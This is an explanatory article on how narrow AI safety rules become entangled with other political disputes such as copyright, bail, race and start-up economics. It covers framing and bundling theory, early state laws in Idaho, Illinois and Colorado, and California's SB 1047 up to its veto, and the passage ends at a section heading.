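# How AI governance proposals become tied to unrelated political controversies

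## How a technical rule becomes a stand-in for another dispute

AI governance covers the laws, standards and public bodies through which governments try to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Many proposals are narrow, requiring a developer to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident. Yet politicians and campaigners in the United States, Britain and the European Union have often fought over such rules as if they were about copyright, jobs, electricity bills, child protection or diversity policy. This is linkage, in which a proposal becomes tied to a dispute that its text addresses only marginally or not at all, so that people support or oppose the proposal based on their side in the dispute.

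In Britain, a plan to test whether AI models could endanger the public became tied to an unrelated dispute over artists' copyright. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes the Labour Party's 2024 promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers then planned a short bill that would require companies to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. TechMarketView (2025) reported that by June 2025 they had abandoned it for a larger bill, at least a year away, that would also deal with copyright. The Guardian reported that ministers had also delayed the testing bill to stay in step with Donald Trump's administration, because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

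### What the rules require, and why few people have a view on them

An evaluation duty requires a developer to run specified tests on a model or let an outside body run them. A release condition bars the developer from putting the model on the market until it meets some standard. In a safety plan, the company publishes which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. In an incident report, it notifies a public authority, within a fixed time, that something has gone wrong. These duties often apply only to frontier models, the most capable general systems, which several laws identify as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Soft rules require notice, consent or disclosure, while hard rules impose tests, audits, bans or liability and give someone the power to enforce them.

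Hardly anyone comes to such a rule with an existing opinion. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe AI between 2019 and 2022 as an issue without established party cues, settled coalitions or a clear statement of the problem. The opinion research they review is correspondingly mixed. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, Democrats were more favourable to developing AI, but party was not significantly associated with how important people thought AI governance was. Later research found Democrats more willing to let the police use AI for purposes such as predicting crime, although they trusted the police less.

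Taxation is a party-owned issue, meaning that voters and legislators already link a fixed position on it to each party. A legislator who must vote on a deadline for incident reports has no such position to fall back on, and may well look for a familiar issue that seems related. Anyone who can supply one has a chance to influence the vote.

### Framing

Framing links a rule to another political dispute by presenting it as a move in that dispute, without changing its text. It often works through the problem definition, the statement of what the rule is meant to fix. Suppose a bill requires companies to test software that screens job applicants. Its sponsor can describe the problem as unreliable software, secrecy, or racial bias. Companies would have the same duty in each case, but the bill would probably face different opponents. Jacobson and colleagues argue more generally that presenting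 AI as a novel problem may avoid triggering party loyalties, while presenting it as worsening an old problem ties it to the parties' existing views on that problem.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960) that people who are losing one political fight have a reason to start another that divides the public differently. He pictured the public as a circle with a line drawn across it. Turning the line puts the same people into different camps, with a different majority. One of his examples is the Populist movement of the 1890s, whose enemies revived old hostility between regions of the country to separate the movement's southern and western branches.

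Intense conflicts tend to displace weaker ones. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, thought a frontal assault less dangerous to a cause than "a flank attack by bigger collateral, inconsistent and irrelevant competitors" for the public's attention. Disputes over technical AI rules are vulnerable to this because many more people feel strongly about their jobs than about evaluation protocols. Schattschneider also argued that a new participant changes a conflict, whatever that participant does. The side that expects to lose therefore has the most reason to bring others in. An agency and a few laboratories might settle the terms of a reporting rule between them, but the balance of power changes once record companies or parents' groups join.

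Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and did not claim he could prove it. He also said that people make millions of attempts to create issues and that few catch on. Anyone who studies only the famous fights over AI bills will therefore see mostly the attempts that worked.

### Bundling

Legislators can link two subjects by bundling them into one bill, so that both pass or both fail. The theory behind bundling comes largely from the political scientist William Riker, who used "heresthetics" to mean the art of winning by changing the choices on offer. In his account, people who expect to lose invent new alternatives. They cannot beat a majority on the question that formed it, so they add a second question on which its members disagree.

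Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out the logic with three legislators and three options. Applied to an imaginary AI bill, their example looks like this:

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing bill | No law | Testing bill with copyright duty |
| 2 | Testing bill with copyright duty | Testing bill | No law |
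| 3 | No law | Testing bill with copyright duty | Testing bill |

Suppose three legislators are considering a testing bill, which Legislators 1 and 2 prefer to no law. Legislator 3, who wants no law, proposes adding a copyright duty, and Legislator 2 votes for the amendment because she thinks it improves the bill. Legislator 1 prefers no law to the amended bill and joins Legislator 3 in defeating it on the final vote. Different majorities prefer the plain bill to no law, the amended bill to the plain one, and no law to the amended bill, so the order of voting decides the result.

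The standard historical case is a school-construction bill in the US House of Representatives in the mid-1950s. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted it, and Republicans and southern Democrats then combined to defeat the bill, as Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) recounts. When Powell planned to revive the tactic in the 1960s, The Harvard Crimson wrote that no Southerner could vote for the bill once the amendment passed.

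Legislator 2 could prevent this by voting against an amendment she likes. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that the tactic succeeds mainly where the added subject is so prominent and easy to grasp that a legislator could not explain such a vote to constituents. All five killer amendments that earlier scholars had identified concerned race. The condition is hard to meet, and successful cases are rare. Between 1953 and 2004 the House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote, 26 of which it had first amended by recorded vote. After statistical tests and a reading of the history, Finocchiaro and Jenkins found five that appeared to have been defeated this way. They concede that their count misses every bill whose sponsors gave up because someone threatened an amendment.

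Even the Powell case is disputed. Several scholars have doubted that enough southern Democrats ever supported the unamended bill, while Evans and colleagues later found party whip counts suggesting it would have passed easily. Once the House has amended a bill, it seldom votes on the original. So when an AI rule fails during a dispute over copyright, it is hard to tell whether the dispute defeated it or it never had a majority.

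### Vehicle, carve-outs and cues

A rule also needs a bill or procedure to enact it, which may be a budget bill, a defence bill or a bill of its own. The choice affects which committee examines the rule, which amendments legislators may offer and which existing disputes surround it. Placing a rule in a budget bill also bundles it with everything else in the budget.

The classic work is by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who traced public issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking across the twentieth century. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), an outline of their later book, argues that different venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time. For example, a science committee may treat a testing duty as a question of engineering while a judiciary committee treats it as a question of liability. Their article *Agenda Dynamics and Policy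 Subsystems* (1991) adds that a change of venue can reverse policy dramatically because it lets in people whom the industry's usual circle had kept out. Their cases run over decades, though, while an AI bill may change committees within weeks.

In October 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the British government had proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Members of Parliament therefore encountered model testing as a cyber security issue. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, however, some in government did not want the bill to cover too many separate subjects.

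Carve-outs are exceptions that drafters write into a proposal to satisfy a group that would otherwise oppose it. They often succeed, but other groups then see that the text is open to bargaining. Each exception also needs a reason, which may start another argument. Exempting small firms from a testing duty, for example, brings competition policy into the debate. The sponsor must then explain to universities, hospitals or open-source developers why their case for an exemption is weaker.

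Cues are signals that let people take a position on a proposal without studying it. Party leaders, witnesses and donors can all give them. Jacobson and colleagues expect credible academics to keep the support of both parties, whereas relying on civil-rights groups or technology executives can provoke an opposing coalition. A company that funds a campaign against a bill's sponsor shows other legislators that they might face one too for supporting the bill, even if the advertisements never mention AI.

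### When linkage gains votes

Proposals that take these routes can still succeed, as in Riker's main example. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates repeatedly adopted a plan under which Congress would choose the president. The plan's opponents wanted an independent executive but could not win on that argument alone. According to *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984), they allied with the small states, which had just beaten many of them over equal representation in the Senate. A committee then devised the electoral college. Electors would meet in their own states, which spared distant delegations the cost of travel, and small states would have extra weight both in the college and in choosing a president if no candidate won a majority. The Convention approved it by nine states to two.

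Powell's amendment drove southern Democrats away from the school bill, whereas the committee's additions brought in delegations without driving many off. Supporters of early state AI laws sought a similar advantage through subsystem shopping, which means choosing a less divided policy field in which to debate a new issue. A sponsor who joins safety to copyright or child protection may therefore be building a majority, and the outcome depends on whether the second subject attracts more of the necessary votes than it repels.

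### Whether the other dispute is "unrelated"

Calling a controversy unrelated to AI governance means taking a position in it. Many people think bias, jobs and creators' rights are central to governing AI. In their view, AI is harming identifiable people now, in hiring, policing and the creative trades, and rules against catastrophe take up legislative time and public attention that those people need. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill directed at threats to human rights. Discrimination would be an important issue in such a bill.

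Others want a narrow safety rule to stand alone. They argue that the harm it guards against could be irreversible, that legislators can agree on a short text sooner, and that each added subject brings its own opponents. The same Mondaq article quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Someone who accepts a figure like that would consider a year's delay over copyright far too risky. However, a narrow bill can still fail. Labour MP Alex Sobel's single-subject bill to prohibit superintelligence lacks government backing and, according to the Mondaq article, is unlikely to get far. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a British government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

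Each camp fears that the other's subject will crowd out its own, and Schattschneider's account of attention gives both some reason to. A dispute can be important even when it is called "unrelated" to a proposal. Powell's amendment addressed federal money for segregated schools, so segregation did bear on school construction. The definition of linkage therefore depends on the proposal's text. A bill that only requires model testing does not address copyright, so trying to make its passage depend on copyright is linkage, whether or not the attempt is justified. A law that forbids discrimination by algorithms does address discrimination, so opponents who attack it on that ground are reading it correctly. Cases are harder to classify when a single clause or definition touches the larger dispute.

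### Survival and the features that might affect it

Survival means the outcome for a rule's core duty, such as the duty to submit a model for testing. It has four steps:

1. Enacted intact: the core duty becomes law substantially as its sponsors first wrote it.
2. Enacted but weakened: the duty becomes law with narrower coverage, softer requirements or less enforcement.
3. Moved to another vehicle or name: the duty leaves its original bill and continues in a different one.
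4. Dead: the duty has neither become law nor found another vehicle.

A later repeal or replacement counts as a change of outcome. The scale does not measure a rule's merit, since weakening a rule may make it a better law, and one that passed intact may do nothing useful.

Seven features of a proposal are plausible influences on where it ends up.

| Feature | What it covers | Why it might matter |
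|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many companies and uses the rule reaches | A wider rule creates more opponents, though also more possible allies |
| Softness | Disclosure and notice, as against tests, bans or liability | Companies can accept a soft rule at less cost |
| Problem definition | What the sponsors say is wrong | Some definitions call up a party-owned issue |
| Coalition | Who supports the rule, and whether both parties do | Mixed support makes a party cue harder to send |
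| Vehicle | The bill or procedure that carries the rule | It brings its own deadline, venue and quarrels |
| Severability | The degree to which one part can be accepted, dropped or enforced without the others | Sponsors can give up a disputed part and keep the core duty |
| Consent of whoever can block | Whether a governor, president, chamber or other veto-holder accepts the rule | One refusal can defeat a rule that has a majority |

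These features overlap. Soft rules attract broad coalitions partly because they demand little, so it is hard to tell from a count of surviving bills whether they survived because they were soft or because they had broad support. Timing adds a further complication, because Jacobson and colleagues found that areas of early agreement on soft rules later became areas of dispute over stronger ones. The need for a governor's consent also makes any theory of linkage hard to test. A governor may veto a bill because of the controversy around it, or may have disliked the rule from the beginning and cited the controversy as a convenient reason.

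## Early state laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, 2019–2022

American state legislatures began regulating particular uses of AI several years before the fights over frontier models. Jacobson and colleagues studied five of these laws, which govern software that scores criminal defendants, screens job applicants, prices insurance and recognises faces. Four of the five won votes from both parties. Legislators debated them before either party had a settled position on AI, so the records are a good place to study when a technical rule becomes a partisan issue.

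### The study and its four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues started with 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, drawn from the National Conference of State Legislatures database. Most set up commissions, encouraged innovation or gave agencies more expertise, and only six imposed rules on the use of AI. Of those six, the researchers left out an Alabama law on facial recognition because they could not get enough of its legislative record. They grouped the remaining five laws into four cases, treating the two Illinois laws as one. For each law, they examined committee and floor votes, testimony and speeches.

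In December 2021 they also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part. People who answer an unsolicited survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and legislators' staff could also respond.

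The study examines four possible triggers of party conflict: how the problem is defined, the policy tool, the stakeholders who testify or lobby, and the policy field. The choice of tool can divide legislators who already disagree about how much government should require of businesses. The field can bring in other disputes, as when a rule on police software raises existing disagreements about policing.

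Jacobson and colleagues distinguish subsystem shopping, the search for a less divided policy field, from venue shopping, the search for a friendly committee, court or agency. A bill on court software might stay in the same committee while the members come to see it as a bill about government technology rather than crime. Sponsors can bring about this change through how they describe the bill, the duties they put in it and the witnesses they invite.

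### What the legislators wanted

Asked to choose between regulating AI now and waiting, 65% of legislators in the survey chose to regulate now, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) agreed that AI needs careful management, though few politicians would probably disagree with that. The parties differed more over who should regulate AI and which uses were dangerous.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
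|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally (hard rules) | 67% | 38% |
| Government should oversee AI without formal regulation (soft rules) | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% |
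| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Another 8% of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's AI capacity and expertise, which would require nothing of companies. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of all respondents supported. Some Republican reluctance may therefore have been more about the size of government than duties on industry.

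Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. With so few, chance is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap on hard rules, but it could easily produce the nine-point gap on privacy. The survey could also have missed a real ten-point difference, so the lack of a significant party gap on regulating now does not prove that the parties agreed.

Jacobson and colleagues also looked for broader patterns in the answers to twelve questions from the 91 legislators who answered them all. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, set enthusiasm for innovation against concern for ethics and regulation, and had little to do with party. Party was part of a smaller pattern that accounted for 21%. In early 2022, legislators' views about AI did not yet divide mainly along party lines.

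### Idaho: a bias test becomes a transparency rule

When deciding bail, some courts consider a software estimate of whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a hearing or commit another crime. As first written, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) barred the state and its local governments from using such an algorithm until tests had shown it to be "free of bias", and required them to publish a report of the tests. It also opened the records behind the algorithm to the public and prevented the algorithm's builder from withholding them from a defendant as trade secrets.

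An algorithm had to predict equally well for people in legally protected classes and for everyone else to pass the test, and its errors had to be balanced between the two groups. On one natural reading, these demands conflict. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and 60% of those flagged in each group miss court. Its warnings are equally reliable for both groups. But if 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second miss court overall, the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 60 people who attend in the first group and only 8 of the 80 who attend in the second. Whether the test was feasible became one of the points in dispute.

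The sponsor, Republican representative Greg Chaney, presented the bill as a measure against racial bias. In Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019), he said some tools had overestimated the risk posed by African Americans, and Democratic senator Cherie Buckner-Webb supported him. At the committee hearing that February, Representative Hartgen denied that the systems were biased in this way.

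Money bail was the other controversy. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, opposed the bill. He told the committee that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, while the danger from algorithms was theoretical. He feared the bill would prevent reform. Many reformers hoped risk scores would let judges release more defendants without asking for payment. The bail industry would then lose customers, so Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had an interest in limiting the algorithms. He played a central part in drafting and amending HB 118, testified for it, and later called it "much needed legislation" in a commentary on its algorithm limits for the legal news site Jurist. Hearing records of the Colorado General Assembly show that he also testified against a 2019 bill on pretrial release there.

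The text of HB 118 required a bias test, so arguments about racial bias were about the bill itself. The fight over money bail comes closer to tying the bill to a separate controversy. HB 118 did not change who had to pay for release, but both the bail insurers and the defence lawyers judged it by its likely effect on who would. Not everyone who opposed the software sympathised with the bail industry. Later that year, Cook (2019) called for an end to cash bail without the use of risk algorithms in *Sakira Cook Oral Testimony for House Subcommittee on Crime, Terrorism, and Homeland*.

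Under pressure at the hearing, Chaney and Clayton turned to the argument that the tools were too secret. Chaney complained that nobody could know how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and said that "at a minimum we need transparency". Clayton argued that outside experts could look for bias once the records were open. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Chaney, holding up his phone, warned that people were growing numb to technology and might come to accept it in criminal justice too. By then the debate was about how government should use AI, a shift that Jacobson and colleagues regard as subsystem shopping.

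The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney then moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole text, dropping the bias test but keeping the duty to open the records. Supporters could now back the bill for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) endorsed it as a restraint on racial bias. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), published the day before the hearing, explained that the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for small government, liked the bill for opening government activity to the public.

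The Idaho Legislature's record shows that the House first passed the amended bill by 66 to 2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate amended it again and passed it by 33 to 0, the House agreed by 60 to 0, and the governor signed it on 28 March 2019. Jacobson and colleagues describe the bill's passage as unanimous, which is true only of the last two votes. Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* lists the law as current in 2026, including a right for defendants to review the calculations behind their own scores. The bill became law in a weakened form, since courts may now use a tool that nobody has tested for bias.

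Chaney's own account suggests that weakening the rule, rather than redefining the problem, may have won the votes. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he recalled that opponents had asked whether strict rules on bias would block reforms that relied on the tools. He was willing to lose the tools if they could not be made fair, but he accepted a bill that would not unfairly keep them out of use. This was a real concession to opponents who cared about bail reform. Because the description of the problem and the strength of the rule changed together, it is impossible to tell from the final votes which mattered more. The bill also had the backing of an organised industry and a Republican sponsor in a legislature that Republicans dominated.

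### Illinois: from consent to racial data

Within two years, Illinois passed two laws on employers' use of AI to analyse applicants' recorded video interviews, and the second required more of employers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) records that the first bill originally required written notice, an explanation of how the AI worked and written consent. The Senate removed the requirement that notice and consent be in writing but still required both. The House had passed the original bill by 101 to 3. The Senate passed its version by 58 to 0, and the House accepted it by 115 to 0.

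No serious opposition came from outside the legislature. In one House committee, three witnesses registered support, two of them from the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, Democratic representative Williams described notice as uncontroversial and said it should apply to technology generally, and Republican representative Davidsmeyer called the bill a personal protection measure. But Representative Flowers, also a Democrat, worried that notice would do little about racial discrimination and would help employers justify using the software.

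In 2021, HB 53 added racial reporting to the law. Representative Jaime Andrade, the chief House sponsor of both bills, proposed that employers who relied solely on AI to choose applicants for an in-person interview should report demographic data to a state department, which would analyse it and report to the governor and legislature, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* specifies race and ethnicity. The rule would not cover employers who also had a person review the videos, and the law contained no means of enforcement.

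The Illinois bill's sponsors themselves wrote race into its text, as Colorado's sponsors later did with their bill. But the objection Jacobson and colleagues report from opponents was about the burden on small businesses, not race. Republican representative Keith Wheeler responded in committee by pointing out that employers would pay no fee and need no certificate. He called the bill a way of "dipping our toe in the water" to learn how AI could be used fairly in hiring. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2021) records a vote of 12 to 0, with Wheeler in favour.

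The opposition appeared later, in the floor votes that LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) lists as 112 to 5 in the House and 43 to 11 in the Senate. Jacobson and colleagues identify the opponents as a small block of Republicans and see an emerging partisan divide. The figures support a modest version of that claim. Votes against in the House rose only from three, on the first passage of the 2019 bill, to five, while those in the Senate rose from none to 11.

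Both Illinois laws kept their main duties, although the Senate had softened the first. The best alternative explanation for the opposition to HB 53 is the one its opponents gave, that reporting costs more than giving notice. Employers would have had to collect and submit data even if the statistics had concerned age or education rather than race. Because HB 53 introduced both race and the reporting duty, it is impossible to separate the effect of redefining the problem from the effect of imposing a stricter requirement in the Illinois case.

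### Colorado: insurance and facial recognition

Colorado's SB 169, enacted in 2021, addressed discrimination in insurance by requiring insurers to test their own use of AI in pricing and report the results. Jacobson and colleagues describe it as having no enforcement. Although the law was relatively mild, it passed on party lines, with Republicans opposed.

The dispute was familiar to both parties. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for the bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents either opposed it or asked for radical changes. Legislators argued about how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether government or the market should correct it. The rule itself concerned discrimination, so neither side had to introduce the issue. Democrats had enough votes to pass the bill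 alone.

A year later, SB 113 imposed stricter requirements than the insurance law but divided the parties less. It paused the purchase of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, created a group to develop policy, and set interim rules. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance law. Stricter rules therefore do not always divide the parties more.

Jacobson and colleagues give the witnesses part of the credit. Six academics took part in the debate on SB 113, all in favour, whereas none had testified on the insurance bill, SB 169. In their survey, both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups worth hearing on the ethics of AI. On AI policy in general, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Insurers, which are established companies with long experience of lobbying, were united against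 SB 169. Only two witnesses opposed SB 113, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017.

The likely users of facial recognition did not rally behind its makers. The state's association of police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases until there were rules and guidance. David Shipley, who ran the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium, argued that the tools could improve public safety under reasonable rules. The bill also covered schools. Jacobson and colleagues think this helped move the debate away from the usual party positions on crime, and that the sponsors gained support by combining two policy fields.

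A simpler explanation is that SB 113 restricted the government while SB 169 regulated private business. Republicans can support limits on what police and schools buy without accepting new duties for companies. Racial discrimination was only one of several concerns about facial recognition, and the police chiefs' position may have reassured legislators more than the professors did. The two debates differed in all of these respects at once. Democrats also controlled the legislature, so SB 113 may not have needed the Republican votes it received. The dispute over algorithmic discrimination returned with Colorado's broader AI law of 2024.

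### Pseudo-consensus and the missing failures

Race was the most consistent trigger of opposition across the five laws. Republicans opposed SB 169 as a party, and a small number opposed HB 53. Both bills centred on racial disparities. Idaho's bill gained support after its sponsor removed the bias test. But the pattern rests on only a handful of laws, and the racial definition often came with a harder or costlier rule, as in Idaho and Illinois.

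Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties voted for the same soft rule for different reasons. Democrats might accept notice and disclosure because nothing stronger could pass, and hope to add to it later. Republicans might see the same rule as an endorsement of the technology, or as a way to head off stricter regulation. If so, a large majority for a soft rule is little indication of whether a stricter one could follow.

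The evidence for these motives is weaker than the evidence for the votes. Flowers did express fear that notice would legitimise the software. But the researchers illustrate the Democratic strategy of starting small with a remark by Wheeler, a Republican, about dipping a toe in the water. Even if the 2019 consensus was partly false, it was real enough for Illinois to pass a second law easily two years later, adding a reporting duty.

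A larger difficulty is that the study includes only laws that passed. Jacobson and colleagues chose enacted measures because these leave fuller records of testimony and votes, and they expect the same triggers to operate in bills that fail. They acknowledge that they could not observe cases in which party conflict prevented a law. Transparency was the problem definition in Idaho, where the law passed, but sponsors of failed bills may have used it just as often. Only a comparison with those bills could show whether it improved a proposal's chances.

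For the same reason, the study is better evidence of how parties vote than of which rules survive. SB 169 divided the parties most sharply of the five, but it became law because the party that wanted it had a majority. The same division could have defeated it in a legislature where Republicans controlled one chamber. Idaho's bill needed Republican votes from the start, and Chaney got them by dropping the test that his bill had originally made a condition of using the software.

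## California's two frontier safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the dangers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Both bills dealt with rare catastrophes and a handful of very large developers, but much of the argument over SB 1047 was about open-source software, start-ups and the state's economy.

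### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

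Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety plan. The plan's tests and safeguards had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

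The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Wiener included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which gave people outside the large companies a reason to support the bill.

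Earlier, stricter versions of SB 1047 would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate first passed it in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1.

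### How the argument spread

Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". A start-up that builds a product on a free model depends on Meta continuing to publish, even though the start-up would never spend $100 million on training.

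Meta's objection had some basis in the bill's text. A developer's duties extended to copies that other people had modified, but a company that has published its weights cannot recall them or see how people use them. Other objections overstated what the bill required. Some open-source developers worried that the models they downloaded would contain a kill switch. The Assembly committee replied that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. It also denied that the bill would impose exorbitant costs on start-ups.

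Investors defended start-ups most forcefully. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that liability would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Opponents also claimed that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products, a claim Transformer calls misleading. It was based on the perjury clause, although that clause concerned false statements to the state. By August, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, AI companies were loudly warning that start-up founders would end up in jail.

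Prominent Democrats and academics connected SB 1047 to the state's prosperity. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state, CoinGeek reported. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in an opinion article that the bill would harm American innovation. Newsom said at a technology conference in September that it would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap.

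Opponents also disputed which harms matter most. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes critics who called the bill alarmist and complained that it did nothing about disinformation, discrimination or job losses. Supporters answered that other bills could deal with those problems, and cited Anthropic's warning that serious misuse of AI might be as little as one to three years away. The critics' complaint was about what the bill left out, so no amendment to its testing rules could have answered it.

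Nearly all of this was framing, since opponents described the bill as a threat to open-source software or to jobs in California but added nothing on those subjects to its text. Companies disagreed with one another about the bill, as did AI researchers, but the dispute did not divide the parties as Colorado's insurance law had. The most influential doubters were Democrats.

### The amendments and the veto

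In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 as written, but attributed much of the opposition to provisions outside what it called the bill's "safety core". In Anthropic's view, that core was that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. The company offered its support if Wiener removed the new regulator, the rules on pricing, the checks on cloud customers and most enforcement before any harm had occurred.

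Wiener accepted many of these requests on 15 August. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Fear | Amendment |
|---|---|
| Founders could go to prison | The perjury penalty went |
| People who adapt open models would become liable | Anyone who spends less than $10 million on further training has no duties as a developer |
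| A new agency would make unpredictable rules | The Frontier Model Division went, and an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Developers would have to guarantee safety | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a familiar standard in accident law |
| The state would punish companies before any harm | Civil penalties would require actual harm or an imminent threat |

Wiener's changes did not resolve Meta's central objection, because a company that published a large model still had duties regarding copies that other people modified cheaply. He also kept the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic had wanted to remove.

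The changes won over few of the bill's main opponents. Anthropic moved to cautious support and Elon Musk also backed the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. Kohler and Klaus think the early wording did lasting damage, since the perjury penalty and unfamiliar legal standards had helped make the bill a "lightning rod". The largest companies may also have disliked the remaining duties enough to oppose them under any description.

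In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even when they performed basic functions. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

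Newsom rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepting that the state might have to act without Congress. He did not mention open-source software, start-ups, shutdowns or audits. He stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed on "specific, known risks". His reasons for the veto therefore included the links opponents had made to the economy and to present-day harms, but not the most heated one.

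Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, did not believe that Newsom vetoed the bill because he found it not comprehensive enough, and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation a more plausible explanation. The lobbying was extensive, with 165 companies and organisations registering their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### The working group and the softer bill

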